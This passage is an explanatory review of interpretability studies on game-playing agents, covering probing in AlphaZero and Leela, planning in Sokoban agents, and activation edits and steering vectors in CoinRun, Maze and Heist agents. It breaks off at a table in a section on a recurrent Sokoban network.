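Each block of the network outputs 16,384 activations, so an ordinary probe could overfit. The experimenters added a penalty on the size of the probe's weights, which sets most of them to zero, and probed every block at many stages of the network's training. They scored probes for numerical concepts with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

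The r² for Stockfish's overall assessment of a position was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and exceeded 0.75 in the tenth block from 64,000 steps onwards. Many other concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results. For many concepts, probes did much worse on the network's input, so the network does make those concepts easier to read.

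Linear probes detected some concepts, including threats and the difference in the number of pieces, best in an early block and much less well in later ones. The later blocks may discard this information after using it, or encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. Either way, probing only the last layer would have missed it.

However, a low score doesn't prove that a concept is absent. Suppose one channel marks the opponent's queen on any square where the player can capture it. A probe needs a separate weight for each of the 64 squares, and the penalty may keep only the weights for squares where captures are common. The probe would then miss the queen on the other squares, even though the channel represents the concept perfectly.

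A probe's large errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of the Stockfish score was furthest off. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Many of these positions were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches such exchanges to the end, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for them, but AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle.

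#### Present but perhaps unused

The probes do not show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves, and McGrath and colleagues say that they measure only correlation. Suppose two units always have the same activation in normal play, but only the first affects the policy's output. A probe can predict the concept equally well from either unit. If it uses only the second, changing activations along the probe's direction will not affect the agent's play.

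Two further analyses made it more plausible that the concepts matter. In one, the researchers predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from the concepts. The difference in material became a useful predictor at around 16,000 training steps, and king safety, mobility and threats from 32,000. In the other, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between versions from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. He thought that the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety. His assessment fits the probe results, but any strong player has to learn these things, whether or not the network uses the directions the probes found.

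An intervention would test those directions, but McGrath and colleagues explain why it is difficult to change one concept alone. If a queen is shielding the king from check, no edit to the board can remove the threat of the queen's capture without changing other concepts too. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may produce a combination that never occurs in play.

### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

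Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't already have, so they couldn't start from labels. Instead, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line that it rejected. They looked for a vector v with as small a total weight as possible that satisfies

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every step t

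where z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations at step t of the preferred and rejected lines. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it makes the pieces more active, for instance, v should represent activity. For lines that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is the other way round.

To test each vector found this way, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept the concept only if the earlier version then improved on the other positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Of those left, 27.1 per cent failed a test of novelty, which required that directions common in AlphaZero's games describe the vector better than directions common in human games.

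Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was scored as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and the number of puzzles per stage.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
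| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop immediately to a particular square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to that square. The pawn's advance weakens the king's defences, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster, who studied this concept, solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

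All four grandmasters improved, but the sample was small, and the puzzles before and after may have differed in difficulty. Student networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on positions chosen for the concept. The grandmasters had no similar comparison group, so some of their improvement may have come from learning AlphaZero's general style.

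#### Amplifying a concept

Schut and colleagues also tested whether concept vectors influence AlphaZero's moves. They changed a layer's activations z to

z′ = (1 − α)·z + α·β·(‖z‖ ÷ ‖v‖)·v

where α and β control the size of the change. They applied this to sets of 100 puzzles with a common strategic theme and counted how often AlphaZero's policy, without search, chose a solution. Amplifying the theme's vector could increase the number of correct answers. Vectors that had separated the concept more reliably on test data produced larger improvements.

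This is evidence that the network uses the directions, although the formula for the edit makes the result harder to interpret. With α = 0.5 and the best value of β, 0.01, the edit halves the original activations and adds a vector only 0.5 per cent as long as they were, so much of the change comes from the shrinking. Shrinking the activations without adding a vector would show how much the vector contributes. But shrinking alone wouldn't explain why better vectors helped more. The puzzles also used themes that chess players already know, so the test provides little evidence about the new concepts taught to the grandmasters.

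### Look-ahead in Leela

Two lines of play are easy to compare when a search program supplies them, but it is harder to tell whether a network looks ahead by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this in Leela Chess Zero with its search turned off. The version they used is a transformer with 109 million parameters that receives grids showing the pieces on the board and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It learned by imitating the results of an earlier model's searches rather than directly from reward, but AlphaZero's policy also learns to imitate a search, so the two differ less than it might seem.

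The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, which leaves a single main line. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If each player's turn counts as a move, h4 is the target square of the third move.

Their probe predicts this square from the activations h, given the target square t₁ of the first move:

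P(third move lands on y) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ · Uᵀ · V · h_t₁ + c)

Here U and V are learned tables of weights and c is a constant. The probe compares the activations at every square y with those at t₁, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On puzzles not used to train it, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time using activations from after the twelfth layer, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela.

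#### Testing whether Leela uses the information

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They altered the board slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, so that Leela's top move was no longer good but the small network's output barely changed. Then they ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

They measured the drop in the log odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's target, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average.

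They also found a connection that may carry this information to the square where Leela uses it. Each attention head in Leela's transformer assigns a weight to each pair of squares, which determines how much information one square receives from the other. One head in the twelfth layer often gives a large weight to the connection from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

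Other heads follow how a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the experimenters stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information from its target square to any square except the one the rook came from. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles, while the same edit to other pieces' heads had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use information about the moves a piece could make after it arrives.

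These results come from puzzles selected to make look-ahead likely. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. When the squares differed, the effects were generally weaker, and the single weight in the twelfth layer mattered less than the other 4,095. Part of what Jenner and colleagues found may be specific to sacrifices.

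Cruz (2025) extends this result in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reporting that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though how much it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. It argues that learned priors, meaning general preferences for certain kinds of move, override the look-ahead. If so, someone who found a good continuation inside the network could still wrongly predict its move.

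### A Sokoban agent's future moves

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent learned from reward over 250 million steps, with no search to imitate, and has no separate model of the game's rules. Its input is an 8×8 grid, with seven numbers encoding the contents of each square. The network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations per square, and updates all three layers three times before every move.

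For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes with different levels. Each probe has five possible answers, the four directions and "never", so a probe that reads a single square needs only 5 × 32 = 160 weights.

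For most squares, the answer is "never", so a probe could be right most of the time without learning anything. The experimenters therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five answers and averaged them. A probe that always predicts "never" scores at most 0.2. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw input. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped the probes on activations but considerably helped the probes on the input. Each square's activations therefore contain information about its future that would otherwise have to come from the surrounding squares.

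The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes often contain mistakes at first, but later updates usually correct them.

#### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. At each square of the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the appropriate direction. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

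| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's vectors worked much better than random ones, so the agent uses the information. Random vectors still succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any strong disturbance along the short route can drive the agent off it. Their success rates also varied widely between sets of vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The 200 levels of each type were rotated and mirrored versions of 25 designs, so the experiment covers fewer distinct situations than levels.

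When the experimenters scaled the vectors down too far, the agent kept to its usual route. Scaling them up too far also made the edits succeed less often, probably because the activations no longer resembled any that occur in normal play.

### A plan or a habit

If an agent always takes its most probable action in a game without chance, its present situation determines everything it will do later. In principle, a powerful enough probe could predict all those moves, even if the agent only reacts to what is in front of it. For example, if an agent has learned to push boxes right in a certain kind of corridor, a probe could predict "right" at every square there, even if the agent has not compared any routes.

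Leela's results could have an explanation of this kind. A knight sacrifice followed by checkmate with a rook is a familiar pattern, and a network that recognises the whole pattern might mark h4 as part of it without working through the moves. Patching shows that Leela relies on the information on h4, but not how that information got there. The experiment with the rook heads suggests that the network computes what the rook attacks from its new square, which makes pure recognition less likely. But Jenner and colleagues don't claim to have found a search, because they didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

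Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave its network 15 extra updates on an unchanged board. Over these updates, the probes' predictions of the agent's later moves steadily improved. In versions of the agent from the first 50 million training steps, better predictions were also associated with a greater benefit from extra computation time. These results are consistent with gradual planning, but any computation that spreads across the board one square at a time would also improve with more updates.

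Tests on 200 specially designed levels give stronger evidence. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing the box onto that target blocks the way to another box at the far end. The agent normally makes this mistake and solves none of the levels. When it has to wait before moving, it solves the great majority, so the extra updates overcome its initial tendency to block the corridor.

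Bush and colleagues could produce the same improvement without the waiting time. In one version of the experiment, they added only the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor. This vector doesn't encode anything about the box, but adding it in the second layer often made the agent push the box out of the way. Simply following arrows wouldn't explain that, because the agent had to change what it did with the box to keep its own path open.

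The opposite edit shows why it is risky to assume that the agent uses any information a probe can read. Probes could read the box's future direction about equally well from all three layers. But on these levels, adding a box vector to the second layer worked no better than adding a random vector, while adding one to the third layer worked much better than adding the agent's vector there. The second layer's box vectors did affect the agent in the levels with two routes, so whether the agent uses information can depend on the layer and the situation.

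Bush and colleagues define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans is mostly examples, such as a predicted route that at first leads two boxes to the same target and later sends one of them elsewhere. A description of the algorithm would be more convincing, and Taufeeque and colleagues have worked one out for a similar agent by reading its channels without probes.

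The main text of the Sokoban study also mentions evidence of planning in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, but it leaves open whether agents in general learn to plan. All the networks that these studies probed in detail receive an encoded board, and the networks' activations line up with the board's squares. In CoinRun, the picture scrolls as the character moves, so anyone probing for one place in the level would first have to locate that place on the screen.

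## Editing and steering networks that have no memory

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so editing the network is a stricter test than probing it. Someone who has mislabelled part of a network is unlikely to predict correctly both which mistakes an edit to that part will make more common and which it will leave unchanged. Agents suit this test because a game program can score their behaviour over thousands of episodes. If an agent fails a proportion p of n levels, the standard error of its failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a failure rate of 0.37 per cent over 10,000 levels, this is 0.06 percentage points, so small side effects of an edit are measurable.

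Agents without memory are easier to test by editing and steering because their choices depend only on the current frame and the weights. An edit at one step can affect later steps only by changing what happens in the game. In a recurrent network, an edit can also affect later steps through the hidden state.

### Blinding the CoinRun agent to saws

The CoinRun agent's designers edited two of the directions they had found by factorising its value attributions, one for saws and one for enemies moving left. A direction v is a list of 32 numbers, one for each channel of the third convolutional layer. From it, they built the matrix

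P = I − v·vᵀ ÷ |v|²

In the matrix P = I − vvᵀ, the identity matrix I leaves activations unchanged, and the second term subtracts the part of them that points along v. Suppose there are two channels, with activations a = (2, 1) and direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The component of a along v is 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2, so P·a = (2, 1) − 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along v, since 0.8·0.6 − 0.6·0.8 = 0.

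The designers built P into the weights of the next convolutional layer. Its filters cover 5×5 positions, and at each position a 32×32 table W holds the weights from the incoming channels to the outgoing ones. They replaced every W with P·W. Because P is symmetric,

(P·W)ᵀ·a = Wᵀ·(P·a)

and the edited layer computes what the original would have computed if v had been missing from its input. Both directions were close to a single channel, so the edit roughly amounts to deleting all the weights that read that channel.

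The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by what it collided with. The last row is for the unedited agent in a version of the game with invisible saws.

| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
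| Original, saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw direction made failures from saws 34 times as common and left other failures about the same, which is strong evidence for the label. The other edit was less precise, because collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 levels to 97, far too large an increase to be chance. The designers point out that enemies can turn round, so an enemy may be moving left when the agent misjudges it and right when they collide. The removed direction may also respond weakly to right-moving enemies. Checking which way the enemies were moving in the frames before each collision would help tell these explanations apart.

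The edit did not blind the agent completely. Invisible saws show how often it fails when it has no information about them, so the share of its ability that the edit removed is

(12.76 − 0.37) ÷ (32.20 − 0.37) = 0.39

or about 39 per cent. A level can contain several saws, but assuming that saws kill at a constant rate throughout a level only changes the figure to about 35 per cent. The designers briefly tried repeating the procedure and could not get beyond roughly 50 per cent without harming the agent's other abilities.

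The network must therefore have other ways of detecting saws. It may use the direction that the designers labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" when they factorised the activations. Removing that direction would probably also affect how the agent handles platforms, which would fit the difficulty of going beyond 50 per cent. The label "saw" was correct for the direction they removed, but assuming that this direction held all the agent's information about saws would have led to a predicted failure rate of 32 per cent instead of 13.

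### Ablations on classifiers

Removing units from image classifiers has similarly selective effects. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while hardly changing overall accuracy. When the five most important units for a class were removed, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 per cent, and when the top ten were removed, it fell by more than 40 per cent. Removing random sets of units made a negligible difference.

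These experimenters searched for the units whose removal did the most damage to the class, so we would expect a large effect. The CoinRun designers chose a direction because of its label and then measured the failures, which is a better test of the label.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing units sometimes improved accuracy on particular classes, and that some units didn't matter. Even after the loss of about 80 per cent of the filters in the most important layers, retraining brought accuracy back to within 4 percentage points of the original. The CoinRun agent, however, had no training after the edit, so its remaining ability to avoid saws must have come from pathways that already existed.

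### An agent that looks for cheese

The best-known steering experiments on a game-playing agent use Maze, the Procgen game in which a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still went to the corner, much as their CoinRun agents ran past a coin that had been moved. They also trained a series of agents with the cheese placed randomly within a larger top-right region.

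In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent from this series that was trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. Training used PPO and ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. The agent's network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, far more than the CoinRun agent's. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and every frame shows the whole maze.

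When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 episodes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese if it was close to the top right corner, a few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line.

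The straight-line distance from the fork is a surprising predictor, because the delay before the reward depends on the walking distance, and walls can make a nearby square a long walk away. The agent might be more attracted to cheese that looks close, but the evidence for this is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the model's accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, and among 13 agents from the series, its coefficient was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

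### Channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive activations in 11 of these channels moved with it. In channel 55, the clearest example, the activation is typically about 0.6 at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere.

If these channels affect the agent only by representing the position of the cheese, their activations should be interchangeable between mazes with the cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this on 200 mazes by replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

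A second measurement, averaged over every free square of 30 mazes, is less favourable. Replacing the activations changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent on average with the cheese in a random place, and by 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same place. So about 70 per cent of the change was unrelated to the cheese's position. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The cheese channels carry the cheese's position, but they also carry other information that the agent uses. An average over all squares may understate the importance of the cheese, since on most squares in a corridor the best move is the same wherever the cheese is.

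#### Sending the agent somewhere else

The researchers then changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting it to +5.5 at a place they chose in channel 55. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese and calculated a path probability for each target square,

P_path = (π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}))^(1/t)

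Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the squares along the shortest path of t steps, and π(a|s) is the probability of the action that leads to the next square. The result is a geometric mean, so it describes a typical step and does not shrink merely because the path is long.

In mazes of 13×13 squares, the average over all targets was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55, and 0.695 when the researchers set one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels. These averages are probabilities per step, not the share of targets that the agent reached. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the agent would follow a 20-step path without deviating about once in 6,000 attempts. But it can also pause or step back and still arrive, so its true success rate is higher.

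The agent is easiest to steer to squares on the route from its starting point to the top right corner. Editing seven of the channels gave a path probability of about 0.9 for squares on this route and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it. The edit still raised the probability for distant squares, but the agent often went towards the corner anyway. Steering was also less successful in larger mazes.

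Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other circuits for finding cheese that they didn't identify, which would resemble the CoinRun agent's extra ways of detecting saws. But the edits may also have imitated cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a pattern over several neighbouring activations in each channel, in proportions that occurred during training. To measure how much of the gap is due to missing channels, researchers could copy all 11 channels from a maze with the cheese at the target and compare the resulting path probabilities with those for real cheese.

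### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues could also make the agent ignore the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at the start, and took the difference in activations:

cheese vector = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

They then subtracted this vector at every step as the mouse moved. At the starting square, the result is exactly A(no cheese, start), so it is no surprise that the agent acts there as if the cheese were gone. At another square s, the subtraction gives

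A(cheese, s) − A(cheese, start) + A(no cheese, start)

which equals A(no cheese, s) only if the cheese changes the activations by the same amount wherever the mouse is. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random vectors of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent instead.

Adding the vector had almost no effect. The vector seems more likely to represent the presence of cheese at a certain place, which the agent can already see, than a desire for cheese, because adding a desire should have made the agent seek cheese more often. This would also explain why a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few it didn't.

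The same caution applies to channel 55. Mini and colleagues describe such channels as representing the agent's goal, but editing them would move the mouse just as well if they only encoded the cheese's location and later layers determined how the mouse responded to it.

Unlike the cheese vector, the CoinRun edit does not depend on position. Its direction has one number per channel, and the edited filters remove that direction everywhere on the screen. The cheese vector has a separate number for each of the 32,768 activations, so subtracting a similar vector would not work well on saws, which move across the screen as the CoinRun level scrolls.

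The researchers made a second vector by changing a maze so that a path reached further into the top right corner, then subtracting the original maze's activations from the changed maze's. Adding this vector attracted the agent to the corner, and Turner, who supervised the project, reports that this worked in a range of mazes. Combining it with the cheese vector could make the agent both ignore the cheese and head for the corner. But subtracting the corner vector didn't make the agent avoid the corner, and nobody has explained why.

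### Later studies

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) examined a network trained on similar mazes and also found a tendency to move towards the top right corner. Its saliency and feature maps do not test the steering, and nobody seems to have independently repeated the steering experiments on the original agent.

Channels dedicated to a single target may be less common in agents that have several targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to reach a gem. The agent had no memory, and its network followed the CoinRun agent's design. The same channels responded to all of these objects, but with different strengths.

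In a maze with one object in each of four arms and no locks, the agent chose the blue key 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it choose the green key 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52 per cent of the time, the highest share for that key. Vectors like those from the cheese experiments were much less effective on this agent.

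#### Vectors that vanish at the fork

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, describe a problem with steering agents that have no memory. Their small agent can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. A common method from language models takes the average activations from examples of the behaviour you want and subtracts the average from examples of the opposite. But when the agent reaches the fork, it sees the same frame whichever way it is about to turn. Its activations h are therefore identical in both sets of examples, and the difference is

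h − h = 0

The routes produce different activations only after the agent has chosen, so a vector calculated from whole episodes describes where the agent ended up and may not influence the choice. In the experiment, steering with this vector changed the probability of the upper route only from 43 to 41 per cent. The cheese vector avoids this problem because it is calculated by comparing a frame with cheese to one without.

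Poupart and colleagues instead calculate

v = average of (G − b) · ∇_h log π(a | o)

where G is the return under a temporary reward for taking the preferred route, b is a baseline, and the gradient shows how to change the activations to make action a more probable when the agent observes o. At the fork, the gradients for "up" and "down" differ even though the activations are the same. Adding the vector raised the probability of the upper route to 82 per cent, close to the 86 per cent from retraining the weights.

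This method needs no interpretation of the network. Poupart and colleagues note that changing an agent's behaviour doesn't by itself establish what a vector means. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* illustrates the same point with a transformer that, unlike the maze agent, receives a buffer of past observations. Steering it with vectors from probes failed. Between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights were then replaced with those from a version retrained for another objective. Over 1,000 episodes, the edited agent did as well on that objective as the retrained version, and the edit didn't require knowing what the weights represented.

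### Activations outside their normal range

The value of +5.5 used in channel 55 is about nine times the normal activation at the cheese, so the agent's response is weaker evidence about ordinary play. Setting all 11 channels to +1.0 worked slightly better than a large edit to one channel, which eases this concern. The single-channel edit may need an extreme value to outweigh the ten other channels that still mark the cheese's old location.

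In Heist, most successful edits to a single position needed activations beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal play. The study relies more on an experiment that set activations to zero, a value within the normal range. Zeroing the activations in three arms of the maze always sent the agent into the fourth, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it out of any chosen arm. But values that are normal in each channel can still form an abnormal combination, since activations in an arm usually approach zero after the agent has collected the object there, not while it is still visible.

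The CoinRun edit raises the same question to a lesser degree. A saw channel is usually zero where there is no saw, but other channels still respond to the saw. If this combination confused the network in general, other kinds of failure should also have become more common, and they didn't.

Poupart and colleagues limit the size of an edit by how much it changes the action probabilities. They measure the change by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and choose the strength

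α = √(2ε ÷ (vᵀ·F·v))

for a permitted divergence ε, where F describes how sensitive the probabilities are to each activation. This makes edits of different kinds easier to compare. It can't guarantee normal activations, though, because a layer may change a lot in ways that barely affect the next action.

### Edits inside the loop

An agent's mistake can end the episode, so small effects accumulate over many steps, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. If an edit adds a 0.1 per cent risk of a fatal mistake at each step, the agent dies in 18 per cent of 200-step levels (1 − 0.999^200). Someone who compared the original and edited networks on recorded frames might not notice any difference. In a maze, by contrast, the mouse can turn round after a wrong step, so a similar edit may barely affect its performance.

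More failures of one kind can also mean fewer of another, because a level can end only once. With invisible saws, the CoinRun agent hit left-moving enemies in 5 levels instead of 16. The number fell because nearly a third of its levels ended at a saw, often before it could meet all the enemies, and not because it had become better at avoiding them. Counting failures per enemy encountered would remove this distortion.

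For the maze agent, Mini and colleagues could separate an edit's direct effect on the agent's choices from the later consequences of those choices. They placed the mouse on every free square and compared the action probabilities with and without the edit. This works because a maze has at most a few hundred free squares and the network has no memory, so only the mouse's position changes from one step to the next. CoinRun has far too many situations to test them all. A researcher could still apply an edit for one step, let the original network play on, and measure how much the changed action affects the rest of the game.

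The effects of steering are harder to predict in a game with opponents. Poupart and colleagues also steered teams in a football simulator, using matches between copies of the same team. A vector meant to increase completed passes raised them from 116 to 134 per match for one team, but lowered them from 70 to 28 for another. One possible reason is that the vector came from matches played before the edit. Once a team plays differently, it faces situations that are rare in those matches, where the same vector may have a different effect.

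## Reverse-engineering a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban

An edit can show that a channel affects an agent's behaviour, but researchers have to read the weights to learn how the network computes that channel. They look for circuits, which *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) defines as parts of a network that implement a recognisable algorithm. Researchers first did this in InceptionV1, most thoroughly for its curve detectors. The most detailed such account of a game-playing agent is the 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, who worked out much of how a recurrent network plans its moves in Sokoban.

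*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites attempts from the 1990s to turn recurrent networks into readable algorithms, which sorted a network's hidden activations into a few states and described its decisions as rules for moving between them. For Sokoban, a list of states would be too long to be useful, since four boxes and an agent can stand in about 38 million arrangements on an empty 8×8 board. A readable account has to consist of rules that apply at every square.

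### The DRC network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network's design, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to test whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. An LSTM is a recurrent layer with gates that control what it stores and outputs. A ConvLSTM computes its gates with convolutions, so its memory is a stack of grids that keep the layout of the board.

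The agent in the 2025 study is a DRC(3,3), which has three such layers and runs all of them three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels. Its cell state c and its output h, which the study calls the hidden state, change as follows:

c = f·c′ + i·j

h = o·tanh(c)

Here c′ is the previous cell state. The layer computes i, j, f and o by applying 3×3 kernels to the encoded screen, the output of the layer below and its own previous output. j and f lie between 0 and 1, while i and o lie between −1 and 1. The third layer's output feeds back into the first, so the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence for each move. Dense layers then produce the policy and the value estimate.

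Most of the agent's memory between moves is in h. Replacing the stored cell state with its average value reduced the solve rate by 21 per cent, and doing the same to f reduced it by 3 per cent. When the researchers did this to i, j, o or h, the agent solved no levels. They therefore concentrated on h.

Taufeeque and colleagues had trained this network for their 2024 study, in which sparse autoencoders yielded no interpretable features beyond those in single channels. The network has 1.29 million parameters and learned from reward over 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. It solves 99.3 per cent of ordinary test levels, 76.6 per cent of medium ones and 42.8 per cent of hard ones.

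The agent solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before it starts playing. If the network first processes the opening frame for six additional steps, during which its moves have no effect, it solves 81.3 per cent of medium levels, 4.7 percentage points more than without those steps. Guez and colleagues found a similar gain in their DRC agents but none in an LSTM without the spatial layout.

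The agent often walks in a circle before it touches a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Giving it six extra thinking steps at the start eliminates about three quarters of the circles in the first five moves. The agent's plan, as measured by a probe for the boxes' future directions, grows by 2.03 squares per step during circles and by 1.37 at comparable times. The agent therefore seems to walk in circles to gain time for planning.

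### Channels that store future moves

The researchers inspected all 96 hidden-state channels across the three layers. They found many "path channels", in which an activation at a square means that the agent will push a box off that square in a particular direction, or will itself leave the square in that direction. Anyone who knows a channel's direction can read part of the plan from its grid without training a probe.

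| Group | What the channels contain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Future pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Future steps in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action at the agent's square | The agent's next move, marked where it stands | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The same move, spread over the whole board | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
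| No label | No pattern that the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Reading them takes some care because many grids are shifted a square or two relative to the board, and some channels mark a future move with a negative value.

To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations with a weighted sum of simple features. For the box channels, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.66 when the features were the current board and the agent's actual future moves, and 0.21 when they were the current board alone. For the unlabelled channels, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.16, so some of these channels probably contain parts of the plan too.

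Some box and agent channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right and the second will later go down. While the first move is pending, the short-term "right" channel keeps the gate j of a short-term "down" channel close to zero. Since the layer stores the product i·j, the later move can't enter that "down" channel, but it remains in a long-term one. Once the first box has passed, the gate opens and the second move enters the short-term "down" channel.

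### How the network builds a path

The grid below shows an idealised plan for a small walled level. The arrows mark the squares where the box channels are active. The agent has to push the box down twice and then right twice, which takes seven moves, including a detour through A3 and A4 to get behind the box.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
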